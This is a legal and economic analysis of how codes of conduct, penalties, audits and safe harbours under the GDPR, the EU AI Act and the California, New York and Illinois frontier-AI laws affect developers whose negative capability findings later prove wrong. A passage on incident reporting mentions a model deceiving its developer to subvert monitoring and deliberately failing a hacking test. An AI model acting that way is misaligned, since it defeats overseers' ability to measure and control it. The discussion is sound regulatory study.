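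### What an approved code proves under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Industry associations can write codes of conduct that specify how it applies to their sector, and a data protection authority approves a code if it contains sufficient safeguards. Under Article 24(3), a company may use its adherence to an approved code "as an element" to demonstrate compliance. Adherence is therefore one piece of evidence and does not create even a rebuttable presumption of compliance.

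*SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, shows how little that evidence can count for. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, copied information from the public insolvency register about people whom a court had released from their remaining debts. The register kept this information for six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years, under a code that the credit agencies' association had written and the competent authority had approved.

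Two people asked SCHUFA to delete their entries, and it refused. The data protection authority found the storage lawful, but the Court of Justice ruled that credit agencies may not keep the information for longer than the public register does. It also ruled that a code cannot set conditions for lawful processing that differ from those in the GDPR. A company must delete unlawfully processed data as soon as possible, so the approved code was no defence to a corrective order.

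The case did not involve a fine, but if an authority had tried to fine SCHUFA for the same storage, the company could have argued that it was not negligent to follow a code that the competent authority had approved. The court was correcting a legal error in the code, whereas a later AI test reveals a new fact about a model, so a developer whose code correctly described its legal duty would be in a better position than SCHUFA.

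### How adherence affects a GDPR fine

Article 83(2)(j) of the GDPR requires an authority to consider adherence to an approved code when it decides whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, says in its Guidelines 04/2022 that adherence "may in some circumstances" reduce a fine. Under the same guidelines, the authority may treat a breach of the code as a reason to increase the fine if the breach is directly relevant to the infringement.

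Even a possible reduction in the fine is unusual in these guidelines, because a company normally gets no credit for doing what the law requires. A clean record, for example, is a neutral factor. Security and design measures may reduce the fine only in exceptional cases, where the company has gone "above and beyond" its obligations.

The guidelines do not specify how much adherence to an approved code should affect a fine. None of their four worked examples of mitigating and aggravating factors involves such adherence. In one, a car rental company helps its customers after a data breach, and its fine falls from €260,000 to €225,000. In another, a sports club repeats an earlier infringement, and its fine rises from €2 million to €2.6 million. The EDPB warns against converting these figures into percentages and applying them to real cases.

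The seriousness of the infringement can affect the fine much more. The starting amount is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a minor infringement, 10% to 20% for a medium one, and 20% to 100% for a serious one. If the Commission adopted this method for the AI developer with a €900 million ceiling, the starting amount would be at most €90 million for a minor infringement and at least €180 million for a serious one. A 13% reduction for following a code would rarely offset that difference.

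Two organisations that promote codes of conduct had asked for firmer rules. SRIW and SCOPE Europe's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines* (2022) proposed three defaults:

- If a company follows an approved code and the authority later adopts a new interpretation of the law without telling anyone, there should be no fine.
- If a company infringes the law through ordinary negligence, its adherence should lower the fine.
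- If it infringes the law through gross negligence, its adherence should raise the fine.

They argued that authorities examine codes closely before approving them, so companies should be able to trust that the interpretation will stay the same. SCOPE Europe has a stake in this because it monitors a code for cloud services. The final guidelines did not adopt the proposal.

The first default would help an AI developer only if the AI Office changed its view of what the law required, for example by declaring that "state of the art" testing had always needed several budgets. It would not cover a later finding made with a new technique, because such a finding changes what people know about the model rather than how the authority interprets the law.

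Decisions in which adherence to a code clearly changed a GDPR fine are hard to find, perhaps partly because codes are uncommon. SRIW and SCOPE Europe described them in 2022 as "largely unknown". A developer therefore cannot use past GDPR cases to estimate how much signing a code would reduce a fine.

### The two rules compared

| Question | 1974 Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove what? | The prosecution proves a departure from the code, and the company then has to prove that it met the duty in another way | The company has to demonstrate compliance, but an authority that wants to fine it must establish an infringement and fault |
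| Does the company's knowledge matter? | Ignorance is not a defence by itself, but what was foreseeable affects what was reasonably practicable | It matters for a fine, but not for an order to delete unlawfully processed data |
| What if technical knowledge moves past the code? | The company may have to do more than the code requires, if this is reasonably practicable | The GDPR's own requirements still apply, but adherence may reduce a fine |

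### Which rule the AI Act resembles

The AI Act has no rule like section 17, and its wording on codes is closer to the GDPR's. Both EU laws let a company use a code to demonstrate compliance (Article 55(2) of the AI Act) and make the code a factor in setting a fine (Article 101).

The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling probably applies to the Code as well. If the Code allowed less testing than Article 55 requires, the Court of Justice would presumably apply the Article. Such a conflict is less likely here, because both texts require state-of-the-art evaluation.

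The British reading also has some support. The AI Act's requirement that developers following neither a code nor a standard show "alternative adequate means" of compliance resembles section 17. Under that reading, a signatory that ignored the Code's rules on elicitation would have to prove that its own method was good enough. The Act's phrase "rely on" also suggests more protection than the GDPR's "element", and the Commission's promise of "increased trust" in signatories is a weaker version of HSE's assurance to employers.

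The British reading is most convincing when the Commission asks a developer to demonstrate compliance, and less so when it seeks a fine. Under a British-style rule, a court could convict the developer in the hypothetical for departing from the Code by using a single fixed budget, unless the developer proved that its test was adequate. Under the AI Act, the departure is only evidence, and the Commission would still have to prove an infringement and fault.

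## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require each large developer of the most capable AI models to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, rather than an approved code of practice. None of the three states sets a minimum standard for capability tests, so if later tests contradict a developer's results, its legal position depends heavily on what it promised and what it told the public.

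### What developers must publish

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same thresholds.

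A framework must describe, among other things, how the developer:

- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- uses outside parties to assess that risk
- incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The model in the hypothetical could pose such a risk because it can break into networks unaided, but a model that only helps a human hacker might not.

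Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A negative finding would normally appear in these summaries. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can verify the developer's claims more easily.

Unlike the EU Code, the three laws do not expressly require a developer to retest an unchanged model after a later finding. A new report is due only when the developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. But a developer that promised in its framework to reassess a model when new evidence appeared must do so.

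A later finding is not usually a reportable incident either, because most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. One exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception is not reportable if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. A model's deliberate failure on a hacking test might therefore be reportable, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than to elicit deception. However, it is debatable whether a capability test is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

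### When a published negative finding proves wrong

All three states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. They make the same exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an honest belief is not enough if a competent developer would have known that the statement was false or misleading.

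The past tense suggests that the state should judge the statement by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, much as the EU Code appears to judge a test by the methods available when the developer ran it.

Suppose the developer tested its model at $500 per hacking task, and outside testers later found the capability at $5,000. The result could depend on what exactly the developer published:

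| Statement and circumstances | Would the exception protect the developer? |
|---|---|
| "We did not find this capability at $500 per task", after scores levelled off | It probably would not need the exception, because the statement is still true |
| "We did not find this capability at $500 per task", while scores were still rising | Perhaps not, because leaving out the trend could mislead readers |
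| "The model lacks this capability", after careful tests with the best methods of the day | Probably, although such certainty is harder to defend |
| "The model lacks this capability", after one small test that the developer honestly thought sufficient | Probably not, because its belief was unreasonable |
| "The model lacks this capability", although staff had warned that a larger test would find it | No |

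A developer might also argue that its statement was true under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only foreseeable risks. If no method available at release could have revealed the capability, "this model poses no catastrophic risk" was arguably correct. That argument would not help a developer that had made an unqualified claim about what the model could do.

The laws are less clear about what happens if the developer leaves the old report on its website after confirming the later finding. They prohibit making a misleading statement but do not expressly require anyone to correct an old one. The developer could argue that it made the statement only once, on the day of release. But if it repeated the claim in its next report, that would be a new statement, and it could no longer call the claim reasonable.

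SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness, whereas US vehicle law expressly requires a maker to prove that it took reasonable care. The burden of proof could decide a case in which the developer kept few records of its test. Employees may provide the missing evidence, since California and Illinois protect staff responsible for assessing serious risks who report violations to the attorney general.

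The exception was not in the first versions of these laws. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments to SB 53. New York originally prohibited only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, according to the National Law Review, which would have protected a careless but honest developer. The final text is stricter on this point because a statement must also be reasonable, although New York's amendments are often described as softening the law.

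### When the developer breaks its own framework

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can be penalized in all three states, and none of the laws makes an exception for an honest or reasonable mistake. Following the framework could therefore matter more to a developer than choosing a good test.

One developer might promise in its framework to test at three budgets up to $5,000 per task, while another promises only a test at $500. If both then test at just $500 and miss the capability, only the developer with the more ambitious framework has broken it. The attorney general would have little to penalise the other developer for if it accurately reported the limits of its test.

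The state would have a stronger case against the less ambitious developer if its framework did not describe how it assessed dangerous capabilities. Each law also penalises a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document". New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A single sentence about testing might be enough in California but not in New York. Even New York's wording, however, does not require the testing to be of a particular quality.

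A developer can also adopt a stricter standard through its framework. If it promises there to follow the EU Code's rules on elicitation, testing with one small budget could breach both the framework and the Code. A general promise to "take account of best practice" would be much harder to enforce, because a developer can consider a method and still decide not to use it.

Developers may change their frameworks without the state's approval, but they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore respond to a later finding by raising its threshold for concern so that the model fell below it again. It would have to justify the change publicly, and the change should not excuse a breach of the old framework.

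### Penalties and the lack of corrective orders

In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and the attorney general must sue to recover it. None of the three laws lists adherence to a code or standard as a reason to reduce the penalty, whereas the EU AI Act and the GDPR both do, in different ways.

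Lawmakers had considered much higher penalties. In California, they cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York's maximum fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The laws do not define how to count violations. Suppose a developer releases five models or major updates and repeats the same unreasonable claim in each report. If every report counts separately, the maximum is $5 million in California. In New York and Illinois it is

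$$\$1\ \text{million} + 4 \times \$3\ \text{million} = \$13\ \text{million}$$

each. The three states together could then demand up to $31 million, since their duties apply in addition to those under other laws. For a developer with revenue of $30 billion, this is about 0.1% of one year's revenue, compared with a ceiling of 3% in the EU.

None of the three laws expressly lets a state order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model because it is dangerous. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. So a developer could pay a penalty for a misleading report and keep selling the model with the same safeguards, unless its framework or another law required it to act.

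This is almost the opposite of the EU's approach, under which a careful developer may avoid a fine but still have to fix its model. A state that wanted the hypothetical model off the market would need to use a power from outside these laws, all three of which leave existing remedies in place.

### Meeting a federal standard instead

SB 53 allows deemed compliance only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules is deemed to comply with California's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal rules. If it fails to meet them, it violates SB 53.

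This provision does not protect a developer whose negative finding proves wrong, because the duty to follow the framework and the ban on misleading statements are in a different section. New York's law has the same limit and also requires the developer to send the state copies of the reports it gives federal authorities.

Illinois goes further by deeming a developer that meets a designated federal standard to comply "with this Act", not only with its reporting rules. The federal standard must require incident reporting and independent audits of the developer's risk assessments. If such a standard existed, a developer could argue that meeting it protected all its conduct, including its published findings. But the Act deems the developer compliant only "to the extent that" it meets the federal requirements, so the attorney general could reply that passing a federal audit does not excuse a misleading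 statement.

Federal law could also displace the state laws. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal executive order calls for challenges to state AI laws but does not itself pre-empt them, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained in early 2026. Because a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court, the article advised companies to assume that California's and New York's requirements remained fully in force.

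### Independent verification in California

CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent checks of AI models on the same day. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the date as 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's summary still describes a new state commission, which the final law does not create.

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how an AI auditor can become an "independent verification organization". An auditor must show that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and is independent of the companies it assesses. Developers do not have to hire a verification organization.

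Verification gives a developer very little formal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This provision does not cover the hypothetical, in which nobody has been harmed and the state seeks a penalty for a misleading statement. The developer could still offer the audit as evidence that its statement was reasonable. An audit that repeated the test at several budgets would help far more than one that only reviewed the company's procedures.

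LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an unsigned summary, describes an earlier version of the law that would have gone further, with bodies that could certify AI systems and a legal presumption that might protect developers in civil actions involving a certified model. A later draft, described by the California State Assembly, defined a type of audit based on an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither the certificate nor the advanced standard, and it states that California is not endorsing any AI system.

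The state therefore has no model certificate to withdraw after a later finding, and the agency can act only against the verifier. It must develop procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's status that take into account, for example, departures from appropriate standards, material misrepresentations in audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence.

Missing one capability would not by itself call a verifier's competence into question if it had used the best methods available, but repeatedly approving tests with a budget that everyone knew was too small would. SB 813 does not specify what happens to earlier audits when a verifier loses its status. A developer that had relied on such an audit in good faith could still use it as evidence, but its value would depend on why the verifier had lost its status.

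AB 1405, the companion law, regulates AI auditors more generally. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit, and they must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks these rules, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

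Each audit report must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If the report showed that the auditor had seen only a summary of the hacking test, the developer could hardly cite the audit as proof that the test was sound.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law sets no later start date for its ban on misleading statements, so the ban presumably applies from 2027.

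The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, public reports and statements. It must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

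A favourable report does not give the developer immunity or a presumption of compliance. Suppose an auditor reports in March 2028 that the developer has followed its framework, and outside testers find the hacking capability in June. Both findings can be correct, because the auditor checked whether the developer had kept its commitments, not what the model could do.

The audit would be more useful if the attorney general accused the developer of breaking its framework. An auditor that had inspected the logs and found every promised run would be a strong witness for the developer, but if it had found only six of ten, its report, which the developer had to publish, would give the state much of its case.

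The law penalises a developer for failing to have an audit but not for receiving a critical one, although any breach behind the criticism can still bring a penalty. If the developer promised in its framework to respond to later findings, the next annual audit might also examine how it responded to this one.

### How each state would judge the developer

| Question after a later finding | California | New York | Illinois |
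|---|---|---|---|
| Does the dangerous capability itself bring a penalty? | No | No | No |
| Does the developer have to follow its own framework? | Yes, since 2026 | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 |
| Does reasonableness excuse a false statement? | Yes, with good faith | Yes, with good faith | Yes, with good faith |
| Does an auditor's opinion decide the case? | No, and audits are voluntary | No, and the law does not require audits | No, but an annual audit provides evidence |
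| What can a federal standard replace? | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Possibly the whole Act |

The amended RAISE Act does not require developers to audit their safety protocols, although JD Supra describes it as doing so. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits third-party audits. New York's new AI office can adopt further rules on reporting and publication. It could, for instance, consider requiring developers to publish the budget behind each negative finding, which would make it easier to judge whether a claim was reasonable without prescribing the test.

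Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine has the better argument on honest mistakes, because the exception for them is worded almost identically in all three laws. A developer can still face different outcomes, because the same conduct may be reviewed by an auditor in Illinois and by no one in New York.

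### Supporters and critics

Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The law's preamble notes that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. Mary Edly-Allen, the senator behind the Illinois law, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Her aim is a good reason to act on a capability finding before anyone is harmed, but the law lets the state penalise broken promises and misleading claims rather than order the developer to remove the danger.

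The audit laws were more contested. The organisation Fathom sponsored SB 813 (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both California bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Business Software Alliance (2025), the software industry's main lobby group, had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405.

Citizen Portal, a weak source that summarises public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits with audited financial statements. The comparison works reasonably well for checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, since the auditor can compare the logs with the framework, but less well for deciding whether those tests were good enough. AB 1405 requires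 auditors to use widely recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist, and there is still no agreed budget, scaffold or scoring rule for eliciting dangerous capabilities.

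## How a shield changes a developer's reasons to test

The US state laws give a developer some reason to promise little, since an ambitious safety framework is easier to break than a modest one. Penalty rules can also affect how hard a developer looks for dangerous capabilities. A simple model of that decision shows when a shield leads to less testing and when it leads to more.

### Expected cost under four rules

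Suppose a developer is deciding how much to spend on testing a new model for one dangerous capability. The more it spends, the more likely it is to find the capability before release, but if it does, it has to pay for safeguards and delay. If it misses the capability, others may find it later, and the developer may be fined. The values here are illustrative, and amounts are in millions of euros.

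| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | Spending on tests before release | The developer chooses |
| $q$ | Chance that the model has the capability | 20% |
| $m(x)$ | Chance that the tests miss the capability if it is there | $2^{-x}$ |
| $S$ | Cost of safeguards and delay if the developer finds it before release | 50 |
| $r$ | Chance that others later find a capability the developer missed | 50% |
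| $R$ | Cost of restricting the model after a later finding | 50 |
| $F$ | Full fine | 250 |
| $H$ | Expected harm to the public from a missed capability | 125 |

Each extra €1 million of testing halves the chance of missing the capability. If $P(x)$ is the fine that follows a later finding, the developer's expected cost is

$$C(x)=x+q\left[(1-m(x))\,S+m(x)\,r\,(R+P(x))\right].$$

The cost $R$ is the same under every rule, because a shield against fines need not block a corrective order. Only $P(x)$ changes:

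- With no shield, the fine is always $F$.
- With a full shield, there is no fine if the developer spends at least the code's minimum, here €2 million.
- With a fine only for negligence, there is no fine if it spends at least €4 million, which the authority considers reasonable care.
- With a reduced fine, it pays 60% of $F$ if it spends at least the code's minimum.

A developer that spends less than the threshold pays the full fine under every rule. The EU Code sets no minimum budget, but a future standard might. If the developer chooses its budget in steps of €1 million, the results are:

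| Rule | Expected cost above the threshold | Spending chosen | Chance of missing the capability | Developer's expected cost | Total cost with public harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $x+10+20\cdot2^{-x}$ | 4 | 6.25% | 15.25 | 15.25 |
| Full shield | $x+10-5\cdot2^{-x}$ | 2 | 25% | 10.75 | 17.00 |
| Fine only for negligence | $x+10-5\cdot2^{-x}$ | 4 | 6.25% | 13.69 | 15.25 |
| Reduced fine | $x+10+10\cdot2^{-x}$ | 3 | 12.5% | 14.25 | 15.50 |

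The last column includes expected harm but leaves out fines, which only move money from the developer to the state.

Without a shield, for example, the developer spends €4 million on tests, expects to pay about €9.4 million for safeguards before release, and expects a later finding to cost it about €1.9 million. Having no shield works well here because the expected fine after a miss, half of €250 million, equals the harm to the public. With a much smaller fine, the developer would test less.

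The full shield costs the developer the least but has the highest total cost. Its effect depends on whether the drafters set the right minimum. If the code's minimum were €4 million, a full shield would produce the same testing as the negligence rule.

### When the code's minimum is the most anyone does

Under the full shield, raising spending on testing from €2 million to €3 million would cost the developer about €1.6 million in all, because it would pay for the extra testing and also be more likely to find the capability and have to buy safeguards. The developer would even have reason to refuse a free technique that cut the chance of a miss from 25% to 6.25%, because using it would raise the developer's expected cost by €0.94 million.

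With a full shield against fines, a developer tests beyond the minimum only if a later finding would be expensive enough without a fine. In the example, $R$ would have to exceed €180 million before it was worth raising spending on tests from €2 million to €3 million. $R$ includes lost customers, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, so a large developer might still test beyond the minimum.

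*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why it helps to leave some liability in place above a minimum standard. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range, from $10,000 to $100,000. With regulation alone, the best single standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care, which is too little for companies that could cause more than $55,000 of harm and too much for the rest.

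If victims can also sue, the regulator can set a lower standard. For companies with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, and most companies spend more than that to limit their liability. If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit to 50%, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, and the best standard rises back to $86.12.

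By this reasoning, a modest minimum in an AI code is acceptable only if a developer still stands to lose something when it misses a capability. A full shield removes much of that risk. The companies Shavell describes pay only after they cause harm, while the Commission can fine a developer before anyone is hurt. Either threat gives a company a reason to do more than the minimum.

The balance between a fixed minimum and liability also depends on who knows most about the risk. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists that factor along with companies' ability to pay, their chance of escaping a lawsuit, and administrative costs. AI developers know their own models best, which favours liability. But an attack on a power grid could cause more damage than a developer could pay for, and investigators might never trace it to a particular model. Both possibilities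 favour a demanding minimum.

### When a fine makes a developer prefer not to look

A fine encourages testing only if outside testers are likely enough to find a capability that the developer missed. Suppose their chance is only 10%. Without a shield, missing the capability costs the developer an expected €30 million, while finding it before release costs €50 million. The developer therefore does no testing, even though the possible fine is €250 million.

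Protecting outside testers would therefore make developers test more. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. It adds that the companies should not be the only judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends a conditional safe harbour for auditors and researchers. It is much more cautious about shields for developers, which it says need to be "very carefully scoped".

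A fine can also discourage a developer from testing again after release. Suppose the model has the capability and a new test would certainly reveal it. If the developer runs the test and must report the result, it pays €300 million for the restriction and the fine. If it doesn't run the test, it has a 50% chance of paying the same amount, or €150 million on average, so it is better off not testing. If the authority waives the fine for findings that developers report themselves, testing costs only €50 million plus the price of the test.

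Under EU law, a developer that was careful the first time it tested has a defence to a fine if later tests contradict its results. The risk of a fine therefore discourages retesting mainly among developers that were careless the first time, which are also the ones that most need to test again.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes a similar effect from a duty to disclose results. In its model, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Consumers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the company is hiding something or never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, information is worth less to the company, so it gathers less.

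Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, except under strict liability, where they are equivalent because consumers always receive compensation. Their case for voluntary disclosure depends on the value of good news to buyers. That case is weaker for dangerous AI capabilities, because the victims of an attack may never have bought access to the model. A better remedy is to require developers to test as well as disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they think regulators know too little to do so.

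Rules that require fault can create the same problem. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that if liability requires at least recklessness, developers may avoid it by not investigating their models' outputs. A negligence rule is less likely to have this effect, because the authority can treat a failure to investigate as negligence.

### Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable care

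The negligence rule did well in the example partly because the developer knew that €4 million was enough. Real developers rarely have such a figure. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987, a working paper later published in revised form) studies companies that know the legal standard only approximately. They take too much care when the uncertainty is small, because a little extra spending removes most of the risk of liability, and too little when it is large, because even a lot of extra spending may not protect them.

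The same thing happens in the example. If the developer thinks the standard is between €3.9 million and €4.1 million, it spends €4.1 million to be safe. If it thinks the standard is equally likely to be €2 million, €3 million, €4 million, €5 million or €6 million, it spends only €3 million.

A code can correct this without giving a shield. Suppose it sets a minimum of €3 million, and the developer concludes that €3 million, €4 million, €5 million and €6 million are now equally likely. Its cheapest choice becomes €4 million, whereas with a full shield at €3 million it would have stopped there. Kolstad and colleagues conclude more generally that when uncertainty leads to too little care, the minimum should be below the ideal level, because the remaining risk of liability pushes companies above the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later pointed out that the argument needs a further assumption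 they considered mild.

Negligence rules may also be cheaper to enforce. Regulators usually check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, while courts examine a company's care only after harm (Shavell, 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). An AI authority could likewise wait for a later finding before examining a test in detail. In the example, with €4 million of testing, it would have to examine the tests for only about 0.6% of releases. However, it would never learn about careless developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

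### Legal certainty and willingness to sign

Supporters of a shield argue that developers will not sign a code unless it protects them. If signing costs the developer in the example €2 million in paperwork and access for evaluators, it would still gain by signing for a full shield, which saves it €4.5 million compared with no shield. It would not sign for the reduced fine, which saves it only €1 million.

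The EU's experience suggests that many companies don't need so much protection. Twenty-one companies signed the whole Code without a promise of immunity, although Meta refused.

Clear procedures can also give developers certainty. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the Commission's draft because it provided "much-needed legal certainty". The regulation sets out how an investigation will run but does not guarantee developers a particular result.

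A more ambitious argument for a shield concerns companies that stay out of the market. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that some safe companies never start because courts sometimes hold such companies liable by mistake. Society would have gained more from their products than the companies would have earned. A regulator can reduce this loss by examining a company's design beforehand and limiting its liability if the design seems safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that the shield should be complete if the social benefits are large enough, and that otherwise compliance should only lower the damages. They suggest that a full shield might suit vaccines but not aircraft.

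Their shield depends on a regulator's judgement of the particular product. The EU Code includes no such step, so a full shield for following the Code would lack the check that justifies theirs.

Civil-society groups emphasise the opposite danger, that developers will not expect fines at all. Soares reports that, before enforcement began, SaferAI's Chloé Touzet wanted the Commission to "use the powers, actively and early". In their letter, SaferAI and the other signatories argued that the credibility of the rules depends on penalties in appropriate cases. The model supports this view, because in it a developer that expects no fine behaves as if it had a full shield with no minimum. But early fines for honest misses would teach developers the wrong lesson, so the Commission would do better to begin by fining clear carelessness or failure to act on a known finding.

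### Outdated codes and industry influence

Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of how narrow an official test can be. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test flame resistance for 30 minutes, but not longer, and did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic. With a full shield, the penalty rules would have given neither group any reason to test further.

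AI codes can become outdated much faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that standards usually change over years while AI capabilities change within months, and that companies optimise for a measure once it becomes a compliance target. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says such a measure can decide liability under EU law, because a claimant will find it much harder to prove that a system is defective if it complies with harmonised standards.

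*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting the methods change. The EU Code's "state of the art" requirement does something similar, but it gives developers less certainty. Lawmakers therefore can't fully satisfy both those who want a predictable shield and those who want current methods.

A shield would also give developers good reason to lobby for a less demanding code. In the example, lowering the minimum for a full shield from €4 million to €2 million saves the developer €2.9 million per release and adds €4.7 million of expected harm to the public.

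Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to help write the standards, and they can reply that practitioners know which tests work. That expertise is a good reason to consult developers, but not to let them set the minimum they must meet to be protected. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight body for auditors with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, several sources of funding, and government approval of its standards. The same arrangement could work for a code on capability tests.

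### Hindsight and small developers

Once everyone knows that a model can break into networks, a test that missed this ability looks worse than it did at the time. If hindsight leads the authority to demand €5 million of testing instead of €4 million, the developer in the example spends the extra million, although the total cost to society rises. If the authority demands €6 million, the developer spends only €4 million instead of meeting the standard and accepts the risk of a fine. The negligence rule then affects this developer as if there were no shield.

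Supporters of a full shield can fairly say that it avoids this problem, because the authority only has to check whether the developer followed the code. A less drastic remedy is to have independent experts judge the original test plan and logs before they learn what the later testers found. They would still know that something had prompted the review, but not which method to look for.

Small developers have a different complaint, that testing costs them a larger share of their income. If a model would earn €12 million before the costs in the example, the company releases it only under the full shield. The public then gets a useful product, but also a 5% chance of an undetected dangerous capability. The danger doesn't shrink with the size of the company, so public funding or shared test facilities would be better help than a weaker standard.

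Fines also work badly on companies that cannot pay them. Suppose a small developer can lose at most €80 million. Its expected cost is €8 million if it skips the tests and €10.75 million if it meets the code's minimum. Neither a large fine nor a full shield is enough to make testing the less expensive choice for this developer, so the authority would have to require an independent test before release.

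### Conditions on a shield

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that the case for shielding a developer is strongest for deliberate misuse by customers that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. The case is less clear when the developer failed to find a capability, because better testing might have revealed it. The paper also opposes giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit. Lawmakers could make developers earn the shield in several ways.

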